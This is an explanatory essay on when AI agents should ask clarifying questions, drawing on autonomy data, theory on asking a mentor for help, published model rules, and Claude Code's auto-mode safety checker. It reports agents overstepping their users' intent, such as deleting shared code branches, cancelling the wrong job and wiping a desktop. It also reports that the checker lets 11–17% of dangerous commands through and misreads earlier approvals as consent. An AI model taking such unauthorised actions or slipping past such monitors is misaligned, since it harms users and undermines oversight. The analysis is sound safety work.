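Experienced users apparently intervene when something looks wrong instead of checking each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

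This works well in programming, where the user can watch the work and undo most of it, but less well for the folder's owner if they have gone to lunch. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The longer an agent runs, the more likely it is that nobody is there to interrupt it or answer a question.

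Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The table lists its most common reasons for stopping, based on a sample of 500,000 turns.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
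| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the 13% are plainly clarifying questions, though offering a choice between approaches can be one too. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. When users interrupted Claude, their most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of those interruptions probably answered questions that Claude should have asked.

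### Can an assistant learn to stop asking?

A new employee asks a lot of questions in the first week and far fewer after a year. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when a machine can do the same without causing a disaster as it learns. Ordinary learning algorithms try everything to see what works, which is unsafe when one option is wiping a folder.

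In their model, an agent makes T decisions. Each time, it sees a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Every action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of getting through that decision without a catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all T decisions. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own:

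R = Π_t μ_t(x_t, m(x_t)) − Π_t μ_t(x_t, y_t)

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and y_t is the agent's action at decision t. If the mentor would get through the whole job safely 99% of the time and the agent 95% of the time, the regret is 0.04. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life we can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was, so it learns only by asking.

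To learn anything from an answer, the agent has to be able to apply it to other cases. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption about this local generalization:

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

If the agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in a similar situation x′, its risk is close to what it would have been with the mentor's own choice for x. The constant L sets how fast the copied choice becomes less safe as the situations grow less alike. If the owner deleted the January newsletter, for example, deleting the February one should be nearly as safe as whatever the owner would have done with it.

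Plaut and colleagues proved that, even under this assumption, the worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of decisions. This means that in the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that a mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof uses a world with many kinds of situation, each with its own right answer that reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and the agent makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the kinds and has to guess in those, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. Local generalization limits how bad each wrong guess can be. With L equal to 1, each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but over 450,000 of them the agent's chance of getting through safely falls to about 1 in 77,000.

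The outlook is much better if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known, learnable class. Rules of the form "delete everything older than some cut-off" are one such class, because each answer rules out many possible cut-offs. One measure of how much a class leaves open is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which it allows every combination of actions. For the cut-off rules it is 1, since no cut-off deletes the newer of two files and keeps the older. Plaut and colleagues require either a finite VC dimension and situations that don't cluster too tightly, or a finite value on a stricter measure called the Littlestone dimension.

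Under either condition, both the regret and the rate of asking can go to zero as the number of decisions grows. The algorithm that achieves this keeps a weight on each candidate rule and shifts the weights as it sees what the mentor does. At each decision it goes through these steps:

1. It picks a rule, favouring those with high weights, and sees which action the rule recommends.
2. It looks for an earlier situation, close to the present one, in which the mentor took that same action.
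3. If it finds one, it acts. If it doesn't, it asks.

The algorithm also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate. The check in the second step requires more than that a file look familiar. If the owner kept the last file that looked like this one, the algorithm can't use that file to justify deleting this one. It also requires a closer match when more decisions lie ahead, since small risks have more chances to add up.

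### Irreversible mistakes and useful work

An assistant that never deletes anything avoids catastrophe but doesn't clear out the folder. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward, in environments where some actions can't be undone and nobody resets the agent.

Regret now means the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same place. Some earlier guarantees compared the agent with an ideal only from wherever the agent had ended up, so an assistant that had wiped the folder would count as performing perfectly from then on. Under the same kind of conditions as before, Plaut and colleagues proved that the average regret per decision and the rate of asking both go to zero, even with infinitely many possible situations. The main step in the proof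 is to show that an algorithm with a general guarantee against catastrophe loses at most T + 1 times its catastrophe regret in reward. Since the catastrophe regret shrinks as T grows, the average loss per decision shrinks too.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a lot of computing, and it has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no current method does. The rate of asking may also fall very slowly. If one number describes each situation, the bound on that rate halves each time the number of decisions grows 16-fold. If ten numbers describe it, halving the bound takes about 4.2 million times as many decisions, and describing an office file surely takes more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting the agent with existing data could improve this a lot.

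The mentor in these proofs also shows the agent the right move for the case at hand, so the agent does exactly as well on that decision as the mentor would. An owner who answers "by project" gives the assistant only a rule, which it must still apply to the contract template. The mentor is also always available and decides the same way however often the agent asks, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment got worse.

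All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor lets through 86% of dangerous commands, an agent with no regret would let them through as well. Plaut and colleagues accept this and think high-stakes uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that where no such person exists, it may be better not to use AI for the job.

### What the laboratories tell their models

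AI companies now publish rules about when their models should ask. In one example of misunderstanding from the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), similar to the shared folder case, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

For ordinary conversation, OpenAI tells the model to give a robust answer or a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions, and ask when appropriate. The model should assume that people want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, "avoiding unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". Before a consequential action, it should lean towards checking if the user may have made a slip, such as leaving out a "not", if an instruction seems at odds with the user's goal, or if the instruction may have come from somebody else, as with text pasted from a web page.

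For longer tasks, the Spec relies on an agreed "scope of autonomy" that defines which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop to ask. A good scope settles the most important uncertainties at the start and avoids needless exchanges later. OpenAI warns against making the scope so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, since that could train them to confirm everything. The assistant may not go outside the scope without approval, even when that seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope expires after a set time.

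OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) covers the subject much more briefly. It tells Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also lists asking clarifying questions "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the behaviours that make Claude annoying and less useful. Anthropic doesn't define "genuine" or "necessary" there, so Claude has to judge both.

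Neither company gives a numerical threshold for how likely a misreading must be before the model should ask. A fixed threshold would be a mistake anyway, because the right one for archiving a file is wrong for deleting it. The Spec comes closer to a usable test, because it ties caution to how much harm a misunderstanding would do and whether anyone could undo it. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so these rules are better evidence of what the companies want than of what their models do.

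### Asking everything at once

If most of the time lost to a question comes from the interruption, the assistant can save time by asking its questions together. In the folder example, the owner lost 5 minutes to each interruption and 3 to each question, so six separate questions used up all the time saved by delegating. If the assistant asks everything in one message, the owner loses the 5 minutes only once, and delegating still saves time with 14 questions.

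Batching wastes questions when one answer would have made another unnecessary. Take the project whose files the assistant may delete only if both the client and the accountant have finished with them, and suppose there is a 50% chance that each has. If the assistant asks the owner about the client first, and about the accountant only after a yes, it asks 1.5 questions on average. At 8 minutes per question, 5 of them for the interruption, that takes 12 minutes. Putting both questions in one message takes 11 minutes, so batching saves only one minute. If interruptions took no time, batching would take 6 minutes and asking separately would take 4.5.

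The bigger weakness is that the assistant can't ask about files it hasn't come across, such as the contract template. The timing study by Gulati and colleagues suggests a compromise in which the assistant could ask about the purpose of the clear-out at the start, deal with the files it is sure about, and save its remaining questions for one more message.

### Stating assumptions and showing drafts

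An assistant can also state its assumptions and let the person object. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. The assistant replies with a list for approval that includes flights from San Francisco, a preference for non-stop, three nights near Canary Wharf and a total budget of $4,000. The user can approve the whole list at once instead of answering half a dozen questions.

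But the user never mentioned a budget. The assistant made up the $4,000, and a user in a hurry may approve it with the rest of the list without ever thinking about what the trip should cost. A stated assumption works as a default and steers the user just as much. The list also leaves out assumptions the assistant doesn't realise it is making, such as that "old" refers to the last-modified date.

A draft, such as a list of the files to delete, can expose these hidden assumptions, because the owner sees the result and not the reasoning. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with drafts. However, reading a list of 400 files carefully is most of the work the owner wanted to hand over. If the assistant has asked questions beforehand, the owner will probably also read the list less carefully, as people did in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. A shorter draft, with only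 the 20 files the assistant found hardest to place, takes less time to read but again depends on the assistant knowing which files it is unsure about.

### Taking steps that someone can undo

The Spec tells models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, ideally ones the assistant can reverse without the user's help. If a user asks the model to unsubscribe them from newsletters and delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive the emails instead of deleting them, and show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. Most agent actions already fit this advice. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions taken through its API are irreversible, though the estimate comes from Claude's reading of single actions, without a view of whole sessions.

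When a step is reversible, the assistant can take it without asking and let the user object afterward. This is how REVOIR could ask fewer questions when corrections were available. Somebody still has to notice the mistake in time, and an action can be harder to reverse than it looks. The assistant can restore the price spreadsheet in a second, but if the billing program ran overnight without it, the wrong bills have already gone out. Anthropic lists such mistakes among the dangers it designs against, for example an agent mistaking a shared resource for one used only for testing.

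This kind of caution also leaves work unfinished. If the disk is full, moving files to a holding folder on the same disk frees no space. Somebody still has to decide later what to delete from the folder, and by then the owner remembers less about the files.

### Remembering answers

The most natural way for an assistant to ask fewer questions is to remember the person's earlier answers. Once it has learned that "old" means "finished projects", it shouldn't ask again next month.

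A saved approval can easily cover more than the person meant to allow. Someone who is tired of approving one Python script may write a rule that allows all of them, and a Python script can do nearly anything on a computer. Claude Code suspends such broad rules while auto mode is on. Automated checks can also interpret an approval too broadly. When Anthropic studied dangerous actions that auto mode had let through, it found that the check had usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. In some cases, it had treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the new one.

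Local generalization is the assumption that similar cases have similar risks, which an assistant needs in order to reuse a remembered answer. Whether it holds depends on what the assistant counts as similar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, an assistant that judged similarity by size alone would treat two very different cases as alike. In the folder, last year's contract and the contract template may look almost identical, but the owner's permission to delete one shouldn't extend to the other.

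Answers also go out of date. The owner may have wanted finished projects deleted when the disk was full, but want them kept now that an auditor has asked for them. The time limit that OpenAI puts on every scope would help if assistants also applied it to remembered answers. The assistant would then have to ask again from time to time, but it could show the rule it has been following and ask whether it still holds.

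### Letting another system check

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. A separate model now reviews risky actions in place of the user. If that model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

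The check should also catch vague orders. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "clean up old branches" (side versions of a program's code). The agent deleted branches from the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode should block both actions, since nobody had clearly authorised them.

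The check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents going further than their users wanted, it missed 17%. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but he points out that 11% of dangerous commands still get through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

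A check like this can also evaluate an action only against what the user has said. It can stop an agent from deleting the contract template on a vague instruction, but it can't determine whether "old" refers to a file's date or its project, because only the owner knows. So it can replace the prompts that people approve without reading, but the agent still has to ask clarifying questions. The owner may be more likely to read those questions with fewer prompts to click through.
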